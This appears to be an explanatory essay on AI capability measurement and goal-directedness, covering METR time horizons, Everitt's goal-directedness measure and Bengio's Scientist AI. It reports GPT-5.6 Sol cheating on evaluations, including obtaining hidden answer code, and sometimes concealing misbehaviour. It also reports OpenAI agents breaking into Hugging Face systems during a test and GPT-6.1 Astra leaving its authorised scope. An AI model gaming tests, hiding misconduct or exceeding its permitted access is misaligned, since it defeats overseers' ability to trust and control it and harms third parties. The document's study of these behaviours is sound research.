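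On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that mathematicians call taste, and a program can't check the results of either.

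### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to report how often their agents complete real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

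The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure. Part of the gap may arise because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

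Naam also says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's own figures for March to October are less discouraging. If β is 0.6 for these tasks too, the rise from 23% to 46% means the 50% horizon grew almost sixfold in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's trend. That calculation depends on the assumed slope, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But the data support the claim that real work is harder than METR's tests more strongly than the claim that progress on real work has been slow.

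### Eleven hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol obtained hidden code that gave the expected answer.

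| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that take people about 30 hours each. It completes three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the experimenters leave those four out. With a β of 0.6, the formula gives horizons of about 7, 123 and 30 hours, respectively. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it also had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

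When Sol cheated, it pursued the score rather than the task the score was supposed to measure. Training with reward can encourage this, because it reinforces whatever passes the check. The cheating could be either goal-directed or a habit in the psychologists' sense. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats. Researchers could run a test like outcome devaluation by giving a model convincing evidence that a high score had no value, or that cheating would lower it, and seeing whether the cheating stopped. If it continued, it would look more like a habit.

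METR also noted that Sol had sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that the problems were so visible. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its chain of thought, because such training would have encouraged it to hide its intentions. Someone who can read a model's honest reasoning may be able to predict what it will do next, which partly answers Sutskever's worry. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

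Two later events suggest that AI systems can pursue a goal beyond the limits people set. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

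The Hugging Face incident is hard to explain as a hot mess, since random errors would rarely add up to a long operation with a recognisable purpose. The test had given the agents something to score well on, so the incident doesn't show that they had a lasting goal of their own, but the goal they were given was enough to cause harm.

### Measuring willingness apart from ability

A model may fail a long task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal.

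They test a model on the parts of a task separately, work out how well it could do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with how well it does. In simplified form, the measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score).

Suppose a model has to stack blocks into the tallest possible tower, but can measure each block only roughly. It has shown that it can average several measurements and stack blocks. If it used both abilities fully, it would score 90 points, while random choices would score 20. If it measures each block once, gives up early and scores 62, its goal-directedness is (62 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 0.6. A weaker model that can score only 50 points, and does, has a goal-directedness of 1.

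Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, putting effort into thinking, and carrying out plans. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and urging it in the prompt to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ, especially if they have had more reinforcement learning on long tasks.

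The measure depends on which goal the researchers choose. A model that cheats to get a high score could be rated as weakly directed at the task but strongly directed at the score. The measure also differs from outcome devaluation, which doesn't show how fully an animal uses its abilities.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour and searches the model's internal activity for information about the goal, before and after the model reasons. The agent did well when the researchers changed the surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant things that resembled a goal affected what it did. That mistake looks like pattern detection, since the agent was responding partly to what goals usually look like.

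### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods may produce agents that deceive people or protect themselves. They propose that developers instead build systems that reason without pursuing goals. Such a system, which they call Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions but would not act.

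The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each is. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and there are two theories about its effects. One has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 1% chance of harm, and the other has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 40% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049, or 4.9%. If people have set a limit of 2%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it.

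In the terms used for rats, Scientist AI would have a model of where actions lead (T) but no values for the outcomes (R). It therefore directly challenges the idea that reason must be goal-directed. If the design works, the system's estimate of the chance that an action causes harm should not depend on how much anyone wants the action to go ahead.

A natural objection is that useful inquiry requires choices. A scientist has to decide which experiment to run, which theories to consider first and when to stop, and these choices are hard to make well without a goal. An AI that can't make such choices might be safe but not very useful.

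Bengio replies that people should make those choices, with the system assisting them. For example, it could estimate how much each of a hundred possible experiments would reveal, because that question also has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The researchers would then choose one, considering its cost, its risks and what they hope to learn.

This reply works for experiments, but less well for the reasoning inside the system. There are too many possible theories to examine, so the system needs some way to decide which to develop, just as AlphaGo needed a way to decide which moves to examine. Even if accuracy is then the system's only goal, as a defender could say, that goal can still concern the state of the world and not just the system's answers, because a system can make its answers more accurate by changing the world. A physician did this when his unwashed hands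 spread the typhoid he predicted. Bengio's design is meant to avoid this by training the system to explain observations it already has, without rewarding it for what happens after it answers.

People could also make Scientist AI part of an agent. If a program repeatedly queried it for the action most likely to make money and then took that action, the combined system would pursue a goal even though its reasoning component had none.
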